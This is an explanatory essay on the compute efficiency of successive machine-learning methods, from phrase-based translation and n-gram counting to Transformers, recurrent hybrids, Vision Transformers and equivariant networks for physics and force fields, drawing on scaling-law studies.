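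Looking up a phrase takes little compute, but a phrase-based translator does a great many lookups. In this test, Moses, the phrase-based system, kept up to 1,000 partial translations at a time, while the neural programs kept five. Moses used around 80 million processor cycles per word (16 threads at 2.4 billion cycles per second, divided by 455 words per second). It had saved most of its compute in training, but used a good deal of that saving on search.

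Google's larger network was slow, and Wu and colleagues considered the compute it needed to run an obstacle to using it. Translating 6,003 sentences took 1,322 seconds on a machine with 88 processor threads and 3,028 seconds with a GPU, which lost time exchanging data with the rest of the machine at every step. Google's own chip for neural networks, the TPU, took 384 seconds. It stored the weights as 8-bit integers, with no loss in BLEU.

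### How much text each method needs

The networks did better in these tests partly because there was plenty of text to learn from. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds of system to translate from English to Spanish, starting with about 0.4 million words and doubling the amount up to 385.7 million. Three of the eleven sizes show the pattern:

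| English words in the training text | Phrase-based, BLEU | Neural, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

With the smallest amount of training data, the network produced fluent Spanish unrelated to the English input. It overtook the phrase-based system at around 15 million words. Between 24.1 and 385.7 million words, each doubling of the data added about 1.35 points to the network's score and 0.9 to the phrase-based system's.

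At 15 million words the two systems translated equally well from the same text, but the network had almost certainly used far more compute. At higher quality the network needed less text. By interpolation, it would have matched the phrase-based system's 28.4 points with about 96 million words, a quarter as many as that system used. This fourfold saving in text doesn't make up for thousands of times more operations, so the network still needed more compute for equal performance. Its advantage was that it could learn to translate better from the same text.

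The crossover also depended on how well people had tuned the networks. In *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich and Zhang (2019) argue that Koehn and Knowles used settings suited to large amounts of text. They repeated the comparison, translating from German to English. With only 100,000 English words, a network with roughly the old settings scored 0, and the phrase-based system scored 15.9. Sennrich and Zhang then gave the network a more modern design, a much smaller vocabulary, smaller training batches and dropout, which randomly leaves out units and words during training to keep the network from memorising the text. This raised its score to 16.6. With 3.2 million words, the improved network scored 32.8 and the phrase-based system scored 26.6.

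The crossover therefore fell from about 15 million words to fewer than 100,000 in two years, although the language pairs differ. At least down to this size, the phrase-based system had done better with little text only because people had much more experience making it work. Early crossovers between a mature method and a new one are likely to be too high for the same reason, whether measured in text or compute.

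### Whether more compute could have saved counting

Extra compute could help n-gram models only if developers used it to count longer sequences or more text, since recounting the same text gives the same counts.

Counting longer sequences soon adds little. According to *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014), the perplexity of a Kneser-Ney model on the One Billion Word test is 67.6 with 5-grams, 64.3 with 6-grams, 63.2 with 7-grams and 62.9 with 8-grams. Most long sequences in a new text do not appear in the training text, so the model falls back on shorter ones. The smaller LSTM did better than the 8-gram model after one pass through the training text. No amount of compute would therefore have let plain counting match it on this training text, so we cannot compare how much compute the two methods need to reach the LSTM's performance.

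More text helps, but with diminishing returns. Koehn and Knowles recall that phrase-based systems had typically gained a fixed number of BLEU points each time the training text doubled, so each equal gain took twice as much text as the last. In their own experiment, the gain per doubling fell from about 1.4 points below 24.1 million words to 0.9 above. When they gave the phrase-based system a language model built from an additional 2 billion words of Spanish, its score rose from 28.4 to 30.4, still below the neural network's 31.1.

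Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, took counting to the scale of modern language models. Their program can count token sequences of any length in a collection of 5 trillion tokens. A table of all these sequences would be too large to store, so the program stores the text with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by what follows it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about 40 steps each for a trillion tokens, and subtracts their positions in the list to get the count. To predict a token, it finds the longest stretch of text immediately before it that also occurs in the collection, and counts which tokens came next there.

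Building the list for 1.4 trillion tokens took two days on one machine with 128 processors. At three billion operations per second for each processor, that is at most about 7 × 10^16 operations. Training a network with 7 billion parameters on the same text would take 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 1.4 × 10^12 ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP, almost a million times as many.

In a test with 360 billion tokens, the model gave the correct next token a probability above one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. Liu and colleagues removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the test, since the model could otherwise have copied the answers. The model was much better at finishing familiar phrases and names than at choosing the first word of a name, which takes knowledge of the subject. It also gives zero probability to many words that do occur, so it has no usable perplexity of its own.

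Counts did improve neural models when the two were combined. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, had a perplexity of 4.65 on the test text. The 13-billion-parameter version reached a lower perplexity, 4.42, when Liu and colleagues mixed its predictions with counts from 1.8 trillion tokens. The smaller network needs less than a fifth as many multiplications per token, so by this measure adding the counts saved a lot of compute when running the model. But the advantage did not carry over to generating text. In early experiments the counts sometimes suggested irrelevant words that derailed the text, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the combination is not ready to replace neural models.

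Neural networks now do both language modeling and translation. Transformers, which beat Google's recurrent translator within a year, are the basis of most current language models, and people also use general-purpose language models to translate. Counting is now used mainly as a tool for working with text, for example to find where a phrase occurs in a model's training data or to remove documents that overlap with a test.

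## Transformers and recurrent networks

The Transformer beat recurrent networks at translation in 2017 with no more training compute than they had used, whereas earlier deep networks had used more than the speech and language models they first replaced. Later experiments suggest that the Transformer's advantage grew as models got larger. It was also a smaller change, from one kind of deep network to another, so researchers could compare the two on the same text with the same training methods.

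### What each network does with a sentence

Suppose a sentence has n words and the network represents each word as a list of d numbers. A recurrent network reads the words in order. At word t, it combines the word's numbers x_t with its memory of the sentence so far, h_(t-1), to get a new memory:

h_t = tanh(W·x_t + U·h_(t-1)).

W and U are d × d tables of weights, and tanh maps each result to a number between -1 and 1. Multiplying the memory by U takes d² multiplications per word, or n·d² for the n-word sentence. The memory is always d numbers long, so by the fiftieth word it has to contain everything the network will use from the first 49.

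A Transformer keeps the numbers for every word and lets each word draw on all the others directly. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the design. Each layer first multiplies a word's numbers by three tables of weights to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It then compares the query of word i with the key of every word j and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

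w_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d).

The new numbers for word i are the average of all the values, weighted by w_ij. In "The dogs near the house are barking", the query for "are" should match the key for "dogs" better than the key for "house", so the plural noun counts for more. Comparing every word with every other takes n²·d multiplications, d for each of the n² pairs, and averaging the values takes another n²·d. These comparisons ignore word order, so the network adds numbers that encode each word's position. In practice, a layer splits the d numbers among several "heads" that make separate comparisons, which leaves the total number of multiplications about the same.

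For a sentence of 50 words and a width of 512, n·d² (for recurrence) is 13.1 million and n²·d (for attention) is 1.3 million. Vaswani and colleagues argued from this comparison that attention takes less computation than recurrence whenever a sentence has fewer words than the network has numbers per word. But both formulas leave out much of the computation. The recurrence formula assumes one table of weights, while an LSTM uses eight. For attention, *Poolformer* (2025) counts another 4n·d² multiplications to produce the queries, keys, values and final output. A Transformer layer also processes each word separately in a feedforward part, which takes 8n·d² in the usual design.

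| Multiplications in one layer, d = 512 | Formula | 50 words | 5,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence, memory weights only | n·d² | 13 million | 1.3 billion |
| Attention, comparisons only | n²·d | 1.3 million | 12.8 billion |
| Whole LSTM layer | 8n·d² | 105 million | 10.5 billion |
| Whole Transformer layer | 12n·d² + 2n²·d | 160 million | 41 billion |

The last formula agrees with the one in *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* (2023), which also counts additions and so gives twice as many operations. At equal width, a Transformer layer therefore needs about 1.5 times as many multiplications as an LSTM layer, even on a short sentence. The comparisons and averaging make up only 1.6% of the layer's multiplications at 50 words, and they don't exceed the rest until about 3,000 words. Since a Transformer layer doesn't take less compute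 to run, Transformers can only need less compute to reach a given result if they learn more from each operation.

### Why recurrence leaves chips idle

A recurrent network can't calculate h_50, its hidden state after the 50th word, until it has h_49, which needs h_48, and so on, so it has to take 50 steps in order. During training, the whole sentence is available, so a Transformer layer can calculate all the queries, keys and values at once and then compare all the queries with the keys at once. The layer takes the same number of successive steps for 50 words as for 5,000.

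A GPU is fast only when it has many multiplications to do at the same time. Suppose a Transformer and a recurrent network each need 100 million multiplications for a sentence, and a chip can do 10 million at once. The Transformer can finish in 10 rounds, while the recurrent network needs 50 rounds of 2 million, which leaves four fifths of the chip idle. Both networks use the same number of FLOPs, but the recurrent network takes five times as long. Training on five sentences at once would fill the chip, and developers do combine sentences this way, but Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits how many long sentences fit.

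The Transformer loses this advantage when it generates text, because each new word depends on the words before it. The computation it needs per word also grows with the length of the text, as it does with speech, while a recurrent network needs the same amount for every word.

Attention also shortens the path between distant words. Information from the first word of a sentence reaches the fiftieth in one step, whereas in a recurrent network it has to persist through 49 updates of the memory. Vaswani and colleagues expected shorter paths to make long-distance connections easier to learn.

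### The first contest

Vaswani and colleagues trained two Transformers, a base model with 65 million parameters and a big one with 213 million, and compared them with the best published translation systems. The table gives BLEU scores and training FLOP for English-to-German and English-to-French translation. The first row is Google's 2016 recurrent system. ConvS2S uses convolutions, which combine each word with its neighbours. The mixture of experts is a recurrent network that sends each word through only a few of its parts. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks.

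| System | German, BLEU | German, FLOP | French, BLEU | French, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent network | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| Mixture of experts | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Base Transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
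| Big Transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

On German, the base Transformer beat every earlier system with a third of the compute of the least demanding one. On French it did worse than all of them, but the big Transformer beat the best single network with about a fifth of its compute. (The text of the paper gives the big model 41.0 on French, not 41.8, which would put it slightly behind the ensemble.)

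These figures aren't counts of operations, though. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by the number of GPUs and by an assumed speed for each type of GPU, so a network that left its GPUs half idle gets credit for operations it never did. Counting gives a different picture. The big Transformer trained for 300,000 steps, each with about 25,000 tokens in either language, and a token and its counterpart together pass through nearly all of its parameters. That comes to

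6 × 2.13 × 10^8 × 25,000 × 300,000 ≈ 10^19 FLOP.

The same method gave about 9 × 10^18 FLOP for Google's network on French, so the two systems did about the same number of operations. The sixfold difference in the table comes mostly from how fully they used their GPUs. The Transformer ran at roughly 40% of the assumed speed and Google's network at under 7%.

With about the same number of operations as Google's recurrent network, the Transformer scored almost two BLEU points higher on translation into French. On German, the base Transformer took about 10^18 FLOP to train. The recurrent network scored 2.7 points lower and took about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP, if its GPUs were as underused as they were on French. When it was introduced, the Transformer therefore used about as much compute as its predecessor or slightly less, and far less GPU time.

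### Where the LSTM falls behind

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and Transformers to predict text from the same web pages, in stretches of 1,024 tokens, and measured the error at different token positions. LSTMs did as well as Transformers on tokens near the beginning of a stretch but worse on later ones. One would expect this if the LSTM's fixed-size memory is the problem, because it has to hold more as the text goes on.

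Kaplan and colleagues plotted these results against the number of parameters, excluding the vocabulary tables. This roughly compares the networks at equal running compute, but it doesn't show how much training compute each needed to reach a given error. The comparison does suggest that the answer depends on text length, since much of the difference wouldn't appear in a test on isolated sentences.

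### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They first tested the better-known improvements one at a time.

Most of the gains from individual changes were small. In a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a newer activation function (the formula applied to each unit's output) cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding positions cut it by a factor of 1.44. Changing where and how the network rescales its numbers between layers cut it by a factor of nearly two. Different schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, made less than 5% difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 gives a predicted gain of 3.55,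 but a Transformer with all four reversed needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one.

Gundlach and colleagues then looked for improvements whose value depends on scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, choosing learning rates separately for each kind of network. They then fitted a curve of the form L = 1.9 + a·C^(-b), where L is the lowest loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) at each amount of compute C.

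| Network | a | b | Compute needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with one layer | 39.7 | 0.067 | 31,000 times more |
| Transformer with older components | 74.9 | 0.089 | 2,400 times more |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 1,700 times more |

The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, so the changes since 2017 shifted the curve without making it much steeper. The LSTM's curve is clearly flatter. With these exponents, the compute-equivalent gain of the modern Transformer over the LSTM is

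f(C) = (C/C*)^(1 - 0.067/0.093) = (C/C*)^0.28,

which nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. The fitted curves cross at about 10^13 FLOP, far below any of the runs in the fit, so the Transformer was ahead throughout the experiments.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of about 200), and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4 (a perplexity of about 81). The second figure probably extrapolates beyond the LSTM data. According to the published fit, an LSTM would need almost 10^18 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, but the largest one in the experiment, with 40 tokens per parameter, used only about 10^17.

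By extrapolation, replacing LSTMs with early Transformers gives a gain of about 77 times at the compute of notable models in 2017, somewhat above earlier estimates of 20 to 60 times. At the compute of such models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the extrapolated gain is 352 times.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other improvement that depends on scale. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times more compute to make their models about five times larger and use only about twice as much text. Later work with a model called Chinchilla found that model size and text should each grow about threefold. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this correction improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels of compute. They assumed that developers had followed the earlier advice, but for many models it isn't known whether they did.

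The remaining improvements contribute a factor of 2.6, which includes an estimate from the literature for mixtures of experts. Together these make

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400,

or 3,360 before rounding. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues divide up the credit on a logarithmic scale. The change from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the total and the better balance between model and text for 16%, so changes whose value depends on scale make up 88%. At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, the total gain could be only about 20, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

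### Progress relative to what

The measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the reference. Suppose a laboratory trains the same Transformer design every year with more compute and changes nothing else. The design seems to become more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the two methods' scaling curves widens with compute, even though it hasn't improved on the previous year's Transformer.

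Gundlach and colleagues calculate the gain for a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers with increasing compute. The gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary Transformers.

This is a problem for forecasts based on effective compute. If much of the past progress in methods came from using more compute on methods with steeper scaling curves, slower growth in compute would also slow the measured progress in methods. Forecasters also usually want to know whether next year's methods will need less compute than this year's Transformers, and rapid progress relative to LSTMs doesn't show that they will.

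### How well the measurement holds up

The largest Transformer in the study used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so estimating the gain at 2023 compute means extrapolating by a factor of about 65,000. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP as measured, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The abstract for an earlier version, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2026, gave the total as 6,930, about twice the revised figure. The total is therefore accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, although changes that depend on scale accounted for most of it in all of these tests.

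The LSTM may also have been weaker than necessary. Gundlach and colleagues gave it one layer because two layers did worse at every size they tried and had a flatter curve. This is good evidence for small models, but the best design at 10^17 FLOP may not be the best at 10^22. They also trained the LSTM by carrying corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, a setting from earlier LSTM work, while the Transformer could learn from connections across all 128 tokens of each sequence. However, 128 tokens is short, and Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that longer sequences would have hurt the LSTM more. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and that similar effort on LSTMs might narrow the gap.

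Two earlier studies seem to contradict the finding that the exponents differ. In the first, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained language models on growing amounts of news text. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which differ considerably in internal structure, had exponents of about 0.066, within 1% of each other. Better designs lowered the error curve in their experiments but never made it steeper. However, both networks are recurrent, and the exponent describes how error falls with more text, not with more compute.

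In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues trained translation networks of about 300 million parameters on up to 512 million sentence pairs. One was a Transformer, and another used a Transformer to read the source sentence and an LSTM to write the translation. Loss fell as a power law in the amount of data, and the same exponent, roughly 1/4, fitted both networks. If one network's loss is 10% higher than the other's on the same data, it therefore needs 1.1^4 ≈ 1.5 times as much data to reach any given loss.

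This study also varied data rather than compute, and its hybrid still used a Transformer to read the source. Bansal and colleagues warn that their finding may not hold for very different architectures. So neither study compared a purely recurrent network with a Transformer at equal compute. Droppo and Elibol made that comparison in speech experiments and also found a steeper curve for Transformers, but with a smaller difference. Their exponents imply that the gain is multiplied by 1.4 for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 1.9 for Gundlach and colleagues. At that slower rate, a gain of 7.9 at 10^16 FLOP would reach only about 60 at 2023 levels of compute, not several hundred.

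It therefore seems likely that Transformers had a steeper curve than the LSTMs they replaced, and much less certain how much steeper.

### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

An LSTM has to go through a text in order because it squashes its memory at every word, and nobody can skip ahead through a long chain of such steps. Newer recurrent layers leave the squashing out of the memory update. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, give the equations for several of them. In Mamba-2, the memory is a table of numbers S, which changes at each word as follows:

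S_t = γ_t·S_(t-1) + v_t·k_t^T.

The number γ_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory to keep. The second term adds the new word's value, filed under its key. Multiplying S_t by the query q_t gives the output. Substituting each step into the next gives

output_t = Σ over s ≤ t of (γ_(s+1) × ... × γ_t)·(k_s·q_t)·v_s.

This is a weighted sum of the values of all the words so far, as in attention, except that the weights fade with distance and don't pass through an exponential. During training, a GPU can calculate these sums for many positions at once. When the network generates text, it can use the first equation instead and update a table of fixed size. Gated DeltaNet, a related design, also erases what the table already holds under a key before writing a new value there.

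*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that after about 32,000 tokens, a layer with ordinary attention has to store 512 mebibytes of keys and values, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about one mebibyte.

In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues compared Transformers with xLSTM, a purely recurrent successor to the LSTM that some of them had developed. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so they did not need to extrapolate far. Their FLOP counts include the compute used for attention, which the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token omits. The xLSTM models had a lower loss at every amount of compute. Their advantage was larger with longer texts, because a Transformer has to use more of its compute to compare tokens, while an xLSTM can use that compute for a larger network.

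The two scaling curves were almost parallel. With 22 training tokens per parameter, the exponents were 0.050 for the Transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM. The Transformer's exponent was also slightly larger at every other ratio of tokens to parameters for which Beck and colleagues report both. If this small difference is real, xLSTM's lead would shrink with scale. They measured only loss, not performance on tasks, and they had an interest in the result. They also fitted the exponents without a limit E, so these aren't comparable with those of Gundlach and colleagues.

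### Hybrids

A fixed-size memory can't keep every detail of a long text. Merrill and colleagues tested this with an artificial task in which a network had to look up the bit at a given position in a list. Transformers and hybrids, which mix attention layers with recurrent ones, did it almost perfectly, while a purely recurrent network got worse as the list grew. On a task that combined lookup with tracking changes, the Transformer and the recurrent network both got worse, and only the hybrid stayed accurate.

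Olmo Hybrid is a language model with 7 billion parameters in which three out of four layers use Gated DeltaNet. Its predecessor, Olmo 3, is a Transformer of about the same size, trained in a very similar way. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% less compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.5x. It reached the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% less, a gain of about 2x. After the first stage of training, the hybrid was worse than Olmo 3 at programming and at some general questions, but further training removed most of these deficits.

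In smaller runs with up to a billion parameters, Merrill and colleagues could not distinguish the exponents of Transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent networks. When they fixed the exponents at a common value of 0.22, the coefficient for the loss due to limited training text was lower for the hybrid, at 83.7 against 94.9. By itself, this difference reduces the text needed by a factor of (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8. Their full fits predict reductions by a factor of 1.3 at a billion parameters and 1.9 at 70 billion. The projection is uncertain, since the range for the difference in loss at 10^22 FLOP includes zero.

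Qiao and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared a Transformer with six hybrids in which every second layer used a method that needs less compute, such as Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. With the same number of parameters and training tokens, all seven models had nearly the same loss. The models were smaller than Olmo Hybrid, with at most 104 million parameters in the main comparison, and half of the hybrids' layers still used full attention, which may explain some of the disagreement. The hybrids can still save compute at equal loss, because comparing tokens is a large part of a Transformer's compute on texts of 16,000 tokens, and the hybrids do it in only half of their layers.

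Qiao and colleagues also tested which layers carry information from distant text. When they limited the full-attention layers of a trained hybrid to the last 2,000 or so tokens, its predictions on long documents became much worse. Limiting the recurrent layers in the same way made little difference. The recurrent layers could in principle carry information from any distance, but in these models they hardly did so.

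Developers have adopted hybrids in several large models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H. The Transformer's advantage over recurrent networks in training compute has therefore mostly disappeared, at least for predicting text, though attention remains more reliable for retrieving details. The recurrent networks that caught up borrowed heavily from Transformers. They train in parallel, use queries, keys and values, and alternate their memory layers with the same kind of feedforward layers. Gundlach and colleagues excluded such designs from their comparison because they wanted a typical LSTM from before 2017. Their factor of 77 is the gap between that LSTM and an entire Transformer recipe, and the results for xLSTM suggest that much of the gap came from parts of the recipe other than attention.

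## Building less structure into the model

Transformers also contain fewer assumptions about their input than recurrent networks, which have to read it in order. An inductive bias is an assumption that a model contains before it sees any data, and hand-written rules are an extreme form of it. In a common reading of AI's history, each new paradigm replaces some of this built-in structure with data and compute. Images and molecules are good domains for testing this reading because researchers can often state the assumption exactly and compare networks with and without it.

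### What an assumption saves and what it costs

A convolutional network finds patterns in an image with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 × 3, that the network slides across the image, multiplying the weights by the values beneath them. The weights are the same at every position, so what the network learns about an ear's shape in the top left corner also applies in the bottom right. This design builds in the assumptions that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears and that neighbouring pixels are related.

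*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), which drops most of this built-in structure. ViT cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and treats them like the words of a sentence. It adds a list of numbers to each patch to mark its position, but before training these numbers contain no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn the layout from examples. After training, nearby patches had similar position numbers, as did patches in the same row or column, which shows that the network had learned the layout.

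A correct assumption reduces the data a network needs, because the network learns about many positions from one example, but a slightly wrong assumption does harm that more data can't repair. In passport photographs, for instance, the position of a shape helps to identify it, and a network that ignored position would lose that information however many photographs it was trained on.

A simple model shows how this leads to a crossover. Suppose that after D training examples a structured network has an error of δ + a·D^(-b), where δ is the error caused by its wrong assumption. A more flexible network has no such limit but starts from a worse level, with an error of a'·D^(-b). The two are equally good at

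D* = ((a' - a)/δ)^(1/b).

With the invented values a = 1, a' = 2, b = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the crossover comes at 10,000 examples. With 100 examples, the structured network's error is 0.11 and the flexible one's is 0.20. With a million examples, they are 0.011 and 0.002. If the assumption is exactly true, δ is zero, there is no crossover, and the structured network needs a quarter as much data as the flexible one to reach any given error.

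The effect of using less built-in structure is harder to predict for compute than for data, because structure also changes how many operations the network does on each example and how efficiently the chip runs them.

### Vision Transformers against convolutional networks

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs on labelled image collections of three sizes, then fine-tuned them (trained them a little further) on ImageNet, a standard test with 1.3 million training photographs. The table gives the percentage of test images that two of the networks labelled correctly.

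| Images in the first stage of training | ViT-Base, 86 million parameters | ViT-Large, 307 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

ViTs trained on 1.3 million images did worse than ResNets, a widely used kind of convolutional network, but they did better when both were trained on the larger collections. In a second experiment, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained both kinds of model on random subsets of the largest collection. A small ViT did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more.

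With plenty of data, the ViTs also needed two to four times less training compute than ResNets to reach the same accuracy, averaged over several image tests. On ImageNet, a ViT reached 80.7% with 5.5 × 10^19 FLOP, while a ResNet needed 9.6 × 10^19. To reach about 87.2%, a ViT needed 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP and a ResNet 3.3 × 10^21. The saving was about twofold at both accuracy levels, although compute grew by a factor of thirty between them. It therefore didn't grow much with scale, whereas the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs seems to have grown.

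Some built-in structure still helped at small scale. A hybrid that passed the image through a ResNet before the Transformer reached 84.9% accuracy with 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, while a pure ViT that used almost twice as much compute reached 84.4%. At the largest size tested, the two had the same accuracy, and the hybrid used slightly more compute.

The ResNets in these experiments may have been too easy to beat. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) point out that many papers compared ViTs with the original ResNet design and gave the ViTs far more compute. They trained NFNets, a newer family of purely convolutional networks, on about 4 billion labelled images. They compared the results with those of published ViTs, estimating how long each model would take to train on the same type of chip, Google's TPU-v4.

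| Network | Core-hours in the first stage of training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | 280,000 | 90.45% |

These figures are chip times rather than operation counts, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that NFNets suit this chip better than other chips. The ViTs also trained on a slightly smaller dataset of 3 billion images. Still, there is no sign that the convolutional network's best achievable performance is lower. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) supports the same conclusion. It describes changing a ResNet step by step to resemble a Vision Transformer while keeping the convolutions, and the result, ConvNeXt, competed well with Transformers. Much of the twofold to fourfold saving in compute therefore probably came from newer design and training methods, not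 from removing the assumption about patterns.

### Rankings that change with size

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained language models of ten architectures, with about 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same web text. They fitted a straight line to each architecture's performance against compute. The ordinary Transformer had the steepest line, with a slope of 0.54, although it wasn't the best model at every size. A version that used convolutions instead of attention had a slope of 0.32.

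At the smallest size, the convolutional model and the Transformer used the same compute and had almost equal perplexities, 12.2 and 11.8, so testing only at that size would have given little reason to prefer either. At the largest size, the convolutional model's perplexity was 5.8 and the Transformer's was 4.4, even though the convolutional model used about 20% more compute per pass.

The result is weaker evidence about structure in general. Performer, one of the models that did worst, replaces attention with an approximation that takes less compute on long texts, which isn't an assumption about language in the same sense. Tay and colleagues also trained every model for the same number of steps with a procedure that closely followed earlier work on Transformers, so the other designs may not have had settings that suited them.

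### Symmetry as the hard test

The assumption that position doesn't matter is only roughly true in images, but some assumptions in physics are exactly true. For example, when a molecule is rotated, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the matching way, or f(g·x) = g·f(x), where g could be a rotation. An equivariant network has this property before training, while an ordinary one has to learn it, often through data augmentation, which here means training on randomly rotated copies of the examples.

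By the simple model above, an exact assumption should never lose its advantage in data. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested whether this also holds for compute. They trained two Transformers to predict where solid objects would be a moment later as they fell and collided. One was equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in space. Training budgets ran from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP, and with the best model size for each budget C, the errors followed these curves:

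- ordinary Transformer: 1.03·C^(-0.268)
- equivariant Transformer: 0.14·C^(-0.236)

The equivariant network had about half the error of the ordinary Transformer at every compute budget. Error fell slowly with compute, so at 10^18 FLOP the ordinary Transformer would have needed about 12 times as much compute to match the equivariant network. The ordinary Transformer's exponent is slightly larger, so the two fitted curves would meet at around 10^27 FLOP if they held that far. But the uncertainty ranges of the exponents overlap, so the experiment gives no good reason to expect a crossover.

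Brehmer and colleagues also varied the number of distinct training examples while keeping compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. With few examples, the ordinary network did far worse than the equivariant one, but augmenting the data with rotated copies closed the gap when training made thousands of passes through the data. When there was enough data to use each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network was still better. Augmentation could therefore make up for a shortage of data, but not for the extra compute the ordinary network needed to learn the symmetry.

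The factor of 12 counts operations, but the equivariant program used its chips less fully, and training times for two networks with the same nominal FLOP could differ by up to a factor of ten. Better software might reduce that difference, but someone paying for chips in 2024 could have lost most of the saving.

### Force fields

Neural force fields predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. They learn from slow quantum-mechanical calculations and give similar answers much faster. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) measured scaling curves for four designs on 34 million molecular structures. All four pass messages between nearby atoms, but they represent geometry differently.

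| Network | How it represents geometry | Scaling exponent | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions, no rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 130 times more |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times more |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change | 0.255 | 15 times more |
| eSEN | More detailed directional features that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 5.6 times more |

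The most structured network has by far the steepest curve, the opposite of what the usual view of built-in knowledge predicts. With these exponents, eSEN's compute-equivalent gain over the unconstrained network grows 4.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the gain of Transformers over LSTMs grew 1.9-fold for the same increase. The order was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of FLOP, so the slower operations of equivariant networks didn't cancel the advantage.

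Data augmentation didn't close this gap. Adding five rotated copies of each example increased training compute sixfold but left the exponent unchanged.

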